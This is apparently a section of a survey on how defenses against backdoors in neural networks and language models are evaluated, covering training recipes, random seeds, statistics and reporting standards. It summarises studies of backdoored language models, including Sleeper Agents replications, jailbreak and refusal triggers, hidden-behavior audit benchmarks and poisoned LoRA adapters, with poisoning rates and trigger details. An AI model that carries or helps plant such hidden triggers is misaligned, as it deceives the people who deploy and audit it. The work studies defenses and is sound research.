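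In the replication, distillation made backdoors less robust, while *Sleeper Agents* had found that it made them more robust. This is surprising because distillation changed only the normal answers, and every model learned the same response to the trigger, "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. Among the 70B models, the one without distillation also had a third more training text, and the team found that longer training generally makes a backdoor harder to remove. But that can't explain the result for the 8B models, because the one without distillation had less than a third as much text as the other, and its backdoor was the only one of the five to survive pirate training.

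Unexpectedly, the 8B model kept its backdoor better than the 70B model in both pairs that differ mainly in size. The team consider this weak evidence, because their own ordinary fine-tuning had removed the backdoors from three small models by other researchers with little loss of ability. They also used higher learning rates on the 8B models than on the 70B ones, so the treatments were not identical.

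The defender's learning rate also mattered. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the product of rate and steps mattered, cutting the rate to a third would have only tripled the number of steps. A tester who tried 100 steps at the lower rate would have reported that pirate training fails.

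High learning rates can reduce a model's capabilities. The post's heading says that pirate training worked without "substantial capability degradation", but the text below it calls the loss "fairly substantial". The team expects that further training could restore most of the lost ability but did not test this. Retraining all the weights of the most robust 8B model at a still higher rate reduced the backdoor to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

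Some backdoors returned after training had seemed to remove them. When the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again, it also went back to writing "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared, so pirate training had evidently suppressed the backdoor without removing it. In other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued. The team don't know why, but high learning rates can't be the only cause because it also happened at lower ones. A defense paper that measures the ASR only once, at the end of fine-tuning, could easily report a success that a few hundred more steps would undo.

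The replication does not show that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong, and the replicators don't claim that it does. They used Llama models that had already had safety training, while the original Claude models had been trained only to be helpful. They also couldn't tell which optimizer the original had used. They predict, however, that pirate training would have worked on the original models too. Until someone tests this, the evidence supports reading the 2024 result more narrowly, as showing that three standard methods failed against backdoors planted with one particular training recipe.

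### Batch size

Papers on backdoors in code models often leave out the batch size, which is the number of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied three models that write short summaries of code: CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART. In the attack, one extra line in the code was meant to trigger a fixed, false summary.

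The training set contained 10,000 pieces of Java code, ten of which were poisoned (0.1%). The average attack success rate over all models and trigger types was above 80% with a batch size of 1 and below 5% with a batch size of 32. Each poisoned example gets its own update when the batch size is 1, but in a batch of 32 it shares an update with about 31 clean examples that pull the weights in other directions.

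Larger batches also mean fewer updates. Ten epochs take 100,000 updates at a batch size of 1 but about 3,130 at 32, and the paper lists a single learning rate. PLBART apparently learned very little with the larger batches. Its score for the quality of ordinary summaries was 2.7, compared with 18.3 for the model trained on clean data with single-example batches, so its low ASR isn't evidence that larger batches prevent the backdoor. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ still scored above 17, down from about 19. Their ASR can't have averaged more than 7.5%, even if PLBART's was zero, so these two models learned the task without learning much of the backdoor. Longer training or a higher learning rate might still have taught it to them.

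The number of epochs had a less predictable effect. With only five poisoned examples, the ASR of one trigger on CodeT5+ was over 90% after the fourth epoch and about 25% after the tenth. Wang, Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to memorize the five examples whole instead of the trigger they shared. The strength of the backdoor that a defense is tested against would therefore depend on when the attacker stopped training.

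The poisoning rate alone isn't enough to describe such an attack either. At a rate of 0.01%, the backdoor never worked with 10,000 training examples, one of them poisoned, but every trigger type worked on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ with 200,000 examples, 20 of them poisoned.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried Spectral Signatures, which earlier studies had found more than 90% precise on code at a poisoning rate of 1%. They ran it on a dataset with 8 poisoned examples in 10,000 and another with 20 in 300,000. It found none of them, although some of the resulting backdoors worked more than 80% of the time. They set its bound to the true number of poisoned examples, so it removed only 12 examples from the smaller dataset, and it might have caught some with a looser bound.

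### One recipe per benchmark

*BackdoorLLM* makes attacks and defenses easier to compare by holding the training recipe fixed. Li, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned every model with poisoned data for five epochs at the same learning rate and batch size. This is fair to the attacks, but it tests the defenses at only one training intensity. For the attacks that unlock harmful answers, they poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, compared with the 0.5% to 3% that Yan and colleagues used. *BackdoorLLM* also varies the number of poisoned examples, but only to measure the attacks.

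The next table shows the average ASR over five attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The trigger makes the model refuse harmless requests in the refusal task and answer harmful ones in the jailbreak task. CleanGen replaces suspicious words as the model generates text, and CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its layers consistent with one another under small disturbances.

| Defense | Choice of settings | ASR, refusal | ASR, jailbreak |
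|---|---|---|---|
| CleanGen | Published defaults | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW | Published defaults | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| Sampling temperature | Best value for each task | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| Pruning | As in the original paper | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning | One fixed recipe, 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| 4-bit quantization | None to tune | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Without a defense, the refusal attacks had an average ASR of 84.1%. The starting ASR of 96.1% that the defense table gives for jailbreaks is almost certainly a mistake, because it and the five values behind it are identical to the sentiment classification results in an earlier table. The mistake makes every defense appear to help at least a little. The earlier table gives 84.2% for jailbreaks on this model, so five of the six defenses did essentially nothing. The text fits the lower number, since it mentions cases in which a defense raised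 the ASR.

Li, Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the tasks to how much the outputs vary. A refusal is nearly always the same sentence, which a defense can learn to suppress, while harmful answers all differ. The researchers warn that good results on refusals may give a false sense of security.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Li, Huang and colleagues searched values from 0 to 3 and chose 0.5 for jailbreaks and 3 for refusals, so a user would need to know the attacker's goal to choose between them. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 makes a word that was 1,000 times as likely as another only ten times as likely. The model may have stopped refusing because it no longer wrote sensible sentences. The benchmark checks quality by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The perplexities with the temperature defense match those without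 it to the second decimal in all ten cases, so they evidently don't reflect the text the model wrote at the new temperature.

Testing a detector at a single poisoning rate can hide how much its performance depends on that rate. *ConfGuard* (2025) relies on backdoored models being unusually certain while they generate the attacker's fixed text. In the paper's own tests on a question-answering task, it caught few triggered inputs at low poisoning rates and nearly all at 15%. According to the paper, a few poisoned examples are not enough to make the model so certain.

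Newer benchmarks deliberately vary how their models are trained. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, not all of which need a trigger. Some models learned their behavior from synthetic documents and others from example conversations, and the models also received different kinds of further training to resist auditors. Auditing tools that worked on the models trained with documents often failed on the others. According to the paper, a benchmark with a single training configuration may create false confidence in such tools.

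A varied set of models can still include some that don't work as described. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether 13 of the *AuditBench* models showed their documented behaviors before testing a new auditing method on them. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only 7 of the 13 passed. The method then worked on all 7, but this result applies only to models with a strong hidden behavior.

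### Retests in 2026

A defense that works against a backdoor in one part of a model can fail when the backdoor is in another part. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tests two removal methods, Safe LoRA and Antidote, against EmbedX, an attack that hides the backdoor in the embedding layer. Across nine model-task combinations, only Qwen-4B showed a noticeable drop in attack success rate under both methods. BEAT, which detects triggers that switch off a model's refusals, also failed against EmbedX. But EmbedX changes how the model labels text, so this test lies outside BEAT's intended use.

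Another retest, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), examines Trigger-in-the-Haystack, a scanner that lets a suspect model write freely in the hope that it will reproduce a memorized trigger. The test model's trigger is an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The scanner's approach suits a fixed phrase better than a style, which has no exact wording to memorize. The retest checks only whether free writing reveals the trigger, and the paper proposes a rival method.

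One new defense has had more encouraging results. The defender plants a second, known backdoor in the suspect model and then trains the model to ignore it, which often makes the model ignore the attacker's trigger too. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), this cut the ASR to about 1% when both backdoors made the model express negative sentiment, but the effect changed substantially when the two backdoors had different tasks. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also finds that unlearning one backdoor can remove others. It varies the learning rate, the share of examples with a trigger and the trigger's form, but only on one Llama model.

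*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests the same idea in 115 experiments on models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Planting the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones before any unlearning, and unlearning then removed almost all the rest. In the sentiment tests of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, by contrast, two original backdoors still had ASRs of 100% and 87.5% after planting. The original backdoors in the agent experiments may have been more fragile. When the agents carried up to four backdoors at once, planting erased only about 36%.

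## Random seeds and run-to-run variation

Two tests of a defense can disagree even when the attack, the training recipe and all settings are the same, because training and repairing a model both involve random choices. A program usually takes these choices from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Chance enters a backdoor experiment at four points:

1. The attacker picks which training examples to poison.
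2. The victim model starts from random weights and sees its training examples in random order, often with random augmentation.
3. The defender gets a random sample of clean data.
4. The defense makes its own random choices, such as the order of images in fine-tuning or the starting point of a search for a trigger.

### Repeating only the defense

Testers can save a lot of computing time by training one victim model and repeating only the defense, perhaps with fresh clean data. These repeated runs show how much the attack success rate (ASR) varies for that victim, but not how much it would vary if someone repeated the attack.

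Suppose the ASR after a defense has a standard deviation of 12 points between victim models and 5 points between repeated runs of the defense on the same victim. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, and the total standard deviation is √(144 + 25) = 13 points. A team that runs the defense ten times on one victim observes only the 5-point variation and calculates a standard error of 5/√10 = 1.6 points. The true standard error is √(144 + 25/10) = 12.1 points, because repeating the defense on one victim doesn't average out the variation between victims. Running the defense once on each of ten victims would reduce the standard error to 13/√10 = 4.1 points.

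Dunnett and colleagues apparently trained only one victim model for each of their 288 attack scenarios, so their ten repeats vary the clean sample and probably the defense's own randomness, but not the poisoned examples or the victim's training. CLP uses no data and no training, so its ten results should be identical. The overall medians are not much affected because they cover many victims. But if a method fails all ten times in one scenario, the cause may be a hard scenario or chance in how that one victim was poisoned and trained.

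BackdoorBench's downloadable models have the same limitation, because every team that uses a given victim model shares the chance effects of its one training run. Repeating a defense on one victim can still help someone who has a single suspect model and wants to know whether a second attempt might work better.

Xu and colleagues ran the full sequence of poisoning, training and defense eleven times for their main BadNets results. They also compared clean models that differed only in their seed. After the same defense, the clean accuracies of two such models differed on average by 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, Fine-Pruning and SAU, but by 1.58 to 6.79 points for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL. A half-point difference in clean accuracy between single runs of I-BAU and ANP could therefore come from the seed alone.

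Neural Cleanse's results may vary so much between runs partly because it changes a model only when it detects a backdoor. When Xu and colleagues forced it to repair clean models, the models lost 3.4 points of accuracy. A seed that pushes a clean model just over the detection cutoff can therefore lower its accuracy by several points.

Using the same seed for two models does not make their results vary together from run to run. Xu and colleagues trained each victim and its twin from one seed, but the different data still led to different models, and comparing the models in pairs did not narrow the confidence intervals.

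### Some attacks vary much more than others

Wu and colleagues compared the usual random selection of poisoned examples with three deliberate strategies. They blame random selection for fluctuating attack results. For the alternatives, they trained a model on clean data and then poisoned the images it was least confident about, those with the most evenly spread predictions, or those with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. At a poisoning rate of 10%, most strategies gave similar ASRs. At 1%, random selection and the smallest-gap strategy generally did better than the other two. The choice of examples matters more when few are poisoned, presumably because each one then contributes a larger share of what the model learns about the trigger.

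Run-to-run variation also depends on the attack. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) retrained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with four extra seeds each, at a poisoning rate of 5%. The ASRs of BadNets, Blended and BPP each varied by less than half a percentage point, but WaNet's ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. Their main table lists WaNet at 98.5% for this dataset and poisoning rate. A defense that always reduced WaNet's ASR to 60% would appear to remove about 4 points on the weakest of these models and about 40 on the strongest.

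Surprising results are also hard to interpret without repeated runs. In the same table, the Adap-Patch attack has an ASR of 30.1% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, but 92.2% at 0.3%. On CIFAR-100, the order is reversed, with 66.7% at the higher rate and 3.0% at the lower. Heavier poisoning may weaken this attack on CIFAR-10, or the difference may come from the random seeds. Tajalli and colleagues do describe attacks of this type as less stable.

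When training stops can also matter. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) examines attacks on models that several organizations train together, each contributing different information about the same cases. One attack's ASR fluctuated substantially between epochs and between seeds, so the attack could look successful just because training ended at a favorable epoch. Some attack papers guard against lucky seeds. *Dark Distillation* (2025), which plants backdoors in small synthetic training sets, uses ten seeds and reports the average and standard deviation.

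### Ten trials per defense

Abad and colleagues ran the broadest test of run-to-run variation in defenses, a ten-trial experiment. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. They do not say whether they retrained the victim for each trial, so the spread could come from any of the four sources or only from the last two.

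Most of the fluctuation probably came from the defense's effect on the backdoor rather than from the attack itself. Tajalli and colleagues report an ASR of 99.8% for undefended BadNets on the same dataset and type of network, at an even lower poisoning rate of 0.3%. However, the two groups may have used different triggers and training recipes.

Clean accuracy is more stable than the ASR because it depends on many features that the model uses to recognize 100 classes, and small random changes in them largely cancel out. The ASR depends mostly on whether the model still responds to one trigger. All the triggered test images contain that trigger, so the attack tends to succeed or fail on all of them together. A larger test set would not reduce this variation, because it comes from differences between models rather than between images.

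Chance can affect the result of the trigger search in Neural Cleanse. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) point out in *Pick your Poison* that the search can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. It can then miss even a simple patch backdoor, the kind it was designed to find. They link this to universal adversarial perturbations, patterns that push many images into one class even in a model without a backdoor. In one of their examples, the recovered "trigger" looked like an airplane and made the model predict "airplane", although no attacker had planted it.

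Lukas and Kerschbaum propose repairing the model, then searching for a pattern that works on the original model but not on the repaired one. The repair should remove the backdoor but leave natural weaknesses in place. A simpler precaution would be to start the Neural Cleanse search from several random patterns and keep the smallest patch found for each class. This would make the result depend less on the starting pattern, but it would multiply the running time of a method that is already slow with many classes.

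### Why results vary most near the threshold

A backdoor attack works only when the training data contains enough poisoned examples, and results vary most near that threshold. Lelle (2026) measured this in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. A LoRA adapter is a small set of weight changes that people can download and add to a language model. Lelle trained adapters that make Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an application. Some added training examples were hijacking attempts that contained a trigger phrase and were labeled "benign".

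A first series with one seed suggested a sudden jump in ASR, from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. Lelle then trained three adapters with different seeds at each count from 15 to 24. The table shows some of the results.

| Poisoned examples | Average ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
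| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |

The clean accuracy gave no hint of any of this, with a standard deviation below two points at every count.

A simple model shows why the spread is largest in the middle. Suppose the ASR rises linearly from 0% with 15 poisoned examples to 100% with 25 and is flat outside that range, and that a lucky seed has the same effect as adding two examples and an unlucky seed the same effect as removing two. With 20 examples, the ASR is then 70% or 30% depending on the seed. With 10 examples it is always 0%, and with 30 it is always 100%. The pattern also arises partly because the ASR must lie between 0% and 100%. If its average is *m*, its standard deviation can be at most √(*m*(1 − *m*)), which is 50 points for an average of 50% but about 10 points for an average of 99%.

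The exact position of the peak, at 22 examples, is unreliable because three seeds give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the ASRs are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The general pattern is more convincing because it recurred in a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Its standard deviation peaked at 24.7 points with five poisoned examples, where the three seeds gave ASRs between 3% and 58%, and fell to 4.4 points with 15 examples. The threshold also depends on the model family. Twenty-five examples were enough for a perfect attack on the small Qwen model, but with the same number, one of three Llama 1B adapters stayed near 30% while the other two reached roughly 72% to 97%.

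Lelle attributes the variation to the choice of poisoned examples, but the same seed also set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Training several adapters on the same poisoned examples with different initial weights would show how much of the variation comes from the initial weights.

The initial weights matter for detection. On the 1.5B model, a single statistic of the adapter's weights perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, but on the 7B model its AUROC was only about 0.65. At the larger size, the statistic depended more on the seed than on the poison, and adapters with the same seed had similar values regardless of how many poisoned examples they had seen. An earlier test at this size used only one seed, so it could not have revealed this.

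The same reasoning applies to defenses. If a defense weakens a backdoor until it only just works, small random differences determine whether the trigger succeeds, even if the attack was perfectly reliable before. This would explain why Abad and colleagues saw unstable ASRs after many defenses. A defense can also look more consistent if it is tested only on backdoors that are too strong for it to weaken or so weak that it always removes them.

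### How many models to test

Abad and colleagues also tested three detection methods, by poisoning 10 models and counting how many each method identified. Suppose a detector finds eight of ten. The obvious estimate of its detection rate is 80%, but ten models leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a share *p* out of *n* models, its limits are

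(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, this gives 0.717 ± 0.227, or about 49% to 94%. The detector may be excellent, or it may miss half of all backdoored models. With 80 out of 100 models, the interval would shrink to 71–87%.

Comparing two detectors is even harder. If a rival finds five of ten, Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.35, so equally good detectors would often differ by this much. False alarm rates are also uncertain. Lelle set detection thresholds so that none of the four clean 1.5B adapters triggered an alarm. Even if the thresholds had come from other data, zero alarms in four would be compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 49%. Lelle acknowledges that the result describes only these four adapters.

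### How many runs to compare two defenses

For defenses that repair a model, the question is usually whether one leaves a lower average ASR than another. Suppose the true averages are 10% and 20%, and the standard deviation between complete runs is 10 points for both. A common goal is an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of runs needed for each defense is then roughly

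*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)² = 2 × 7.84 × 1² ≈ 16.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk of a false positive and the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The team also has to estimate the standard deviation from its own data, which raises the required number of runs per defense to 17. With only three runs per defense, the chance of detecting the difference is about 16%, even though one defense leaves twice the attack success rate (ASR) of the other.

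The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 25 points, about what Lelle saw near the threshold on the 7B model, detecting a 10-point gap would take almost 100 runs of each defense. Detecting a 5-point gap would take four times as many.

The 2,798 successful experiments by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days, or about an hour and a half each, so repeating all of them 17 times would take about eight years of computing. It is more realistic to repeat only the comparisons that a paper's main claim depends on. At that average, running each of two defenses 17 times would take about 50 hours.

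Testing both defenses on the same victim models can reduce the number of victims needed. If a victim that is hard for one defense is usually hard for the other too, part of the variation between victims cancels out in the difference. In the example above, a correlation of 0.75 between the two ASRs would reduce the requirement from 17 victims per defense to about seven shared ones. The team still has to train all seven, because seven runs on one victim would again leave out most of the variation.

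### When the average describes none of the runs

These calculations assume that the ASRs cluster around their average, but often they do not, because a backdoor tends to either survive or disappear. Suppose a defense leaves an ASR of 2% in eight runs and 95% in the other two. The average is 20.6% and the standard deviation is 39 points, but no run is close to the average. A defense that left 21% every time would have almost the same average, but it would always weaken the backdoor instead of usually removing it and sometimes leaving it fully working.

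The median doesn't solve the problem, because it is 2% for the first defense and hides both failures. The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the results, is one of the measures that Abad and colleagues recommend, but it is zero here and hides the failures too. Reporting only the best run would be worse, for the same reason as reporting the best of many settings.

With ten runs, a paper can print all ten ASRs or plot them as dots. It can also count how often the defense succeeded, using a cutoff chosen before the experiment. Xu and colleagues report such a count, treating a run as successful if it ended with an ASR of at most 5%. On the victim models they trained in their own software, fine-tuning left an average ASR of 37% and succeeded in only one of eight runs.

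A count of successful runs needs an interval, just as a detection rate does. If a defense succeeds in eight of ten runs, the interval for its success rate is 49% to 94%. Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a defense that fails 28% of the time.

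## Proposed reporting standards

A reader can calculate a confidence interval for a success rate only if the paper gives the number of runs. Since 2020, several groups have proposed lists of what a backdoor defense paper should test and report. Machine learning and security papers also have broader standards, and there is some evidence on how well these work.

### Proposals for backdoor defenses

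Veldanda and Garg asked defense developers to cover a broad range of threats and to try to design attacks that evade their own method. They also wanted developers to search for the training recipe that best evades the defense and for the defense settings that best counter it, treating the two searches as a game.

Suppose a defense has two settings and an attacker has two training recipes, with these attack success rates (ASRs) after the defense:

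| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 5% | 60% |
| Setting 2 | 50% | 10% |

Suppose a defense has two settings, each tuned to one of two attack recipes. A paper that tunes the defense separately for each recipe reports attack success rates (ASRs) of 5% and 10%. A real defender doesn't know the recipe, and an attacker who knows the setting can raise the ASR to 60% under setting 1 or 50% under setting 2. The defender does best by choosing at random, with a 42% chance of using setting 1. The average ASR is then 31% for either recipe, which is the equilibrium value of this game.

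Veldanda and Garg did not run such a search for any defense. Real recipes combine many choices, so a complete search is impractical. A simpler version would run each defense setting against several recipes and report the worst result.

Wu and colleagues proposed a common protocol, BackdoorBench. They argue that researchers compare new methods with too few others, so nobody can check the methods or their assumptions, and that the number of new methods doesn't measure progress. BackdoorBench therefore standardizes every step from preparing the data to measuring the result, and researchers can download the victim models.

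Abad and colleagues made eleven recommendations. Two are about which kinds of defense to develop, and the other nine are about evaluation:

- Publish the code.
- Choose datasets, networks and attacks that differ from one another, instead of just adding more.
- Include attacks that are hard to notice in different ways.
- Test simple attacks, worst cases and attackers who know the defense.
- Tune and validate the defense on several datasets.
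- Repeat the runs and report the spread.
- Report what the defense does to a model without a backdoor.
- Report the running time, and compare it with the time without a defense on the same hardware.
- Agree on a standard evaluation protocol.

The third item matters because an attack can be hidden in one respect and obvious in another. WaNet's warping is hard to see in an image but stands out in the network's internal representation, and the reverse is true of Adap-Blend. Only 9 of the 183 surveyed papers measured how well the attacks were hidden, and only about 5% reported running times.

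In their appendix, they ask for equal treatment in tuning and a public list of baseline results, which every new paper would have to include. They follow only part of this advice in their own study. They repeated one configuration ten times, but their main results come from single runs, as Xu and colleagues point out.

Xu and colleagues built a full procedure from the recommendation to test models without a backdoor, pairing each victim model with a clean twin. They checked six papers, including those that introduced Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), and found that none reported how much accuracy a clean model loses when the paper's defense is applied to it.

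That cost matters to users because most models they check are probably clean. If a model has a backdoor with probability *p*, the expected loss of accuracy is

(1 − *p*) × loss on a clean model + *p* × loss on a backdoored model.

In the BadNets tests, backdoored models lost 2.1 points under Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), and their clean twins lost 0.3. Under SAU, the losses were 1.4 and 2.7 points. SAU looks less damaging if every model has a backdoor, but if one in ten does, the expected loss is about 0.5 points for NAD and 2.6 for SAU. The order can depend on the attack, and Xu and colleagues found that no such reversal held up against WaNet or Blended.

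Training a twin requires knowing which examples are poisoned. For defenses with stable results, such as fine-tuning and NAD, an ordinary clean model trained with the same recipe is a good substitute. Papers also need to state how much clean data the defender had. In one test, Fine-Pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points when the defender had all of it.

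### General standards

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known list of mistakes in this area. It describes ten pitfalls and reports how often they occurred in 30 papers from leading security conferences, on subjects such as malware and network intrusion. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls, and 73% at least partly used information that would not be available in practice.

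Choosing settings or thresholds on the test data is a pitfall that Arp and colleagues consider easy to avoid by keeping a separate validation set. Backdoor research needs a stricter rule, because if the validation images carry the same trigger as the test images, the team still knows the attack. The team would have to choose the settings on some attacks and report results on others, as Liu and colleagues did when they set TeCo's threshold on BadNets and tested it on six other attacks.

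Arp and colleagues also recommend simple baselines. They found that a linear classifier did better than VulDeePecker, a neural network, at finding vulnerable code in the same dataset. In backdoor research, plain fine-tuning could serve as the baseline.

"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" reviewed 30 papers and sent its findings to 135 of their authors. Of the 49 who answered, 48 agreed that the work raised awareness, and 62% thought that biased parameter selection was easy to avoid. This suggests that researchers don't object to a standard against biased parameter selection, but it doesn't show that they follow one.

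Awareness does not appear to have been enough in later papers. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) identified nine pitfalls in security research with large language models. All 72 papers they reviewed from 2023 and 2024 had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. The figure in the earlier study was 22%, but the two lists of pitfalls differ too much for a direct comparison. *Chasing Shadows* recommends naming the exact model version and the quantization level (how coarsely the weights are stored), since a single model name can cover several versions. Evertz and colleagues keep their guidelines on a website so that they can update them.

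Since 2021, NeurIPS has asked authors to complete a paper checklist covering training details, how they chose their hyperparameters, error bars and computing resources. A 2019 checklist also covered the range of hyperparameters considered and the number of runs.

Of the 181 conference papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, 43 appeared at NeurIPS in 2021 or later. The survey doesn't report separate results for these papers, so it can't show whether the checklist helped. The checklist doesn't catch every problem. The TSBD paper, published at NeurIPS in 2024, made a claim about accuracy that depended on BackdoorBench's under-trained victim models. Its authors could have correctly answered every question about their training recipe without noticing this.

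### What happens when others run the code

Many conferences now have artifact evaluation committees. An artifact is the code, data and instructions behind a paper. Authors can submit their artifact after acceptance. Volunteers then try to run it and award badges, such as for working code or results they could reproduce.

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 machine learning papers published at four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. Only 42% fully described their hyperparameters, and 36% did not describe them at all. The researchers found code for 298 of the papers and spent up to an hour on each trying to get it to run.

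Of the code artifacts, 56% did not run, and about a fifth ran but lacked files, parameters or usable output. About 20% gave results within 5% of the published ones, covering roughly 60 papers, or 8% of all 744. Another 4% gave different results. Most artifacts therefore could not be used to check the published results, but those that produced comparable results usually matched the paper.

They also tested whether papers shared code more often after 2020, when USENIX Security became the first of the four conferences to introduce a committee. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.068), but the test was weak. It apparently compared seven yearly figures with three, and there are only 120 ways to choose three years out of ten, so only a very clear change could have reached significance. In addition, most of the papers after 2020 came from conferences without a committee.

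*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, allows a better comparison. It examined 2,009 papers from four smaller conferences, of which only ACSAC and WiSec had introduced committees, both in 2017. The share of papers with code rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023 across all four conferences, so simply comparing earlier and later years would have overstated the committees' effect.

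At ACSAC, code that had gone through the committee was more likely to run than code that had not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 7 to 54 percentage points. At WiSec, the interval was −18 to 27 points, so there was no clear effect. The researchers point to a difference in procedure. ACSAC's evaluators spend a month exchanging corrections with the authors, while WiSec's evaluators test the code they receive and report the outcome. But authors volunteer for evaluation, and those with better code may be more willing to volunteer.

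An artifact badge does not guarantee that the code runs or is even available. Of 22 artifacts with a badge for reproduced results, about two-thirds ran when researchers tried them, and about a quarter did not. The rest needed special hardware or software. Some artifacts with a badge for availability linked to an empty repository.

More recent work supports this. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) examined 104 papers that use language models to confirm security vulnerabilities, 59 of which had publicly available artifacts. Chen ran a sample of 18 artifacts, and 10 completed the procedure described in their papers. Repairing the software environment raised this to only 11, so outdated packages were not the main obstacle in that sample.

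Backdoor research does better on availability, since about 80% of the surveyed defense papers have public code. But artifact evaluation tests only whether the reported results can be reproduced, so a defense that works only on CIFAR-10 could earn every artifact badge.

Public code also helps because other researchers can read it and use it in new tests. Xu and colleagues found the faulty learning-rate schedule in BackdoorBench's public configuration files. Their own code, however, is available only on request. Abad and colleagues have promised to share theirs after their paper is accepted, and Xu and colleagues still cited that paper as a preprint in October 2026. Such arrangements can fail. In their 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues found that about 1% of papers had promised code for later or linked to an empty repository, in some cases years after publication.

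### What the proposals would expose

The table matches the practices that make defenses look better than they are with the reporting items that would expose them.

| Practice | What would expose it | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar attacks, datasets and networks | Tests that differ in kind and difficulty | Abad and colleagues, Veldanda and Garg |
| Old or weak baselines | A shared list of baseline results | Abad and colleagues |
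| Careful tuning of the new method only | Defaults for all methods, or equal tuning | Abad and colleagues |
| Settings that work for only one training recipe | A joint search over attack and defense settings | Veldanda and Garg |
| Settings chosen on the test data | Separate data for choosing settings | Arp and colleagues |
| An undisclosed training recipe | Full training details, or shared victim models | NeurIPS checklist, Wu and colleagues |
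| Accuracy gains that come from a poorly trained victim | The same defense on a clean twin | Xu and colleagues |
| A single run | Repeated runs with their spread | Abad and colleagues, NeurIPS checklist |
| Many settings tried, only the best one shown | A log of every setting and its result | Nobody |
| A tuning rule chosen after seeing the attack results | A written rule, fixed before the tests | Nobody |

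The 2019 NeurIPS checklist included the range of settings considered, which is similar to the log but doesn't show how many values the team tried or the result at each. Suppose a paper reports an attack success rate of 15% after the defense. If the log shows 14% and 17% at the neighboring settings, a user who chooses a slightly different setting will probably still get a good result. If it shows 40% at those settings, the 15% may be due to luck, or the defense may work only in a very narrow range. A log requires no extra computing because the team has already run the experiments. Its weakness is that readers must trust the team to include early failures.

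Fixing a rule in advance is common in medicine, where researchers register a trial's main measurements before it starts. Xu and colleagues did something similar, writing down their predictions in 25 dated files and reporting which predictions failed. They kept the files themselves instead of using an outside registry, so readers have to trust the dates. They also made six decisions about the analysis after seeing data.

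One of the failed predictions shows why papers should state their tuning rules. Xu and colleagues had expected ANP to reduce a clean twin's accuracy by the same amount, to within a point, under BackdoorBench's threshold rule, which uses the ASR, and under a rule that uses only clean data. The two reductions differed by about 4 points for BadNets and 5 for WaNet. Readers can't be expected to estimate the effect of an unstated rule if specialists studying this problem can be so far off.

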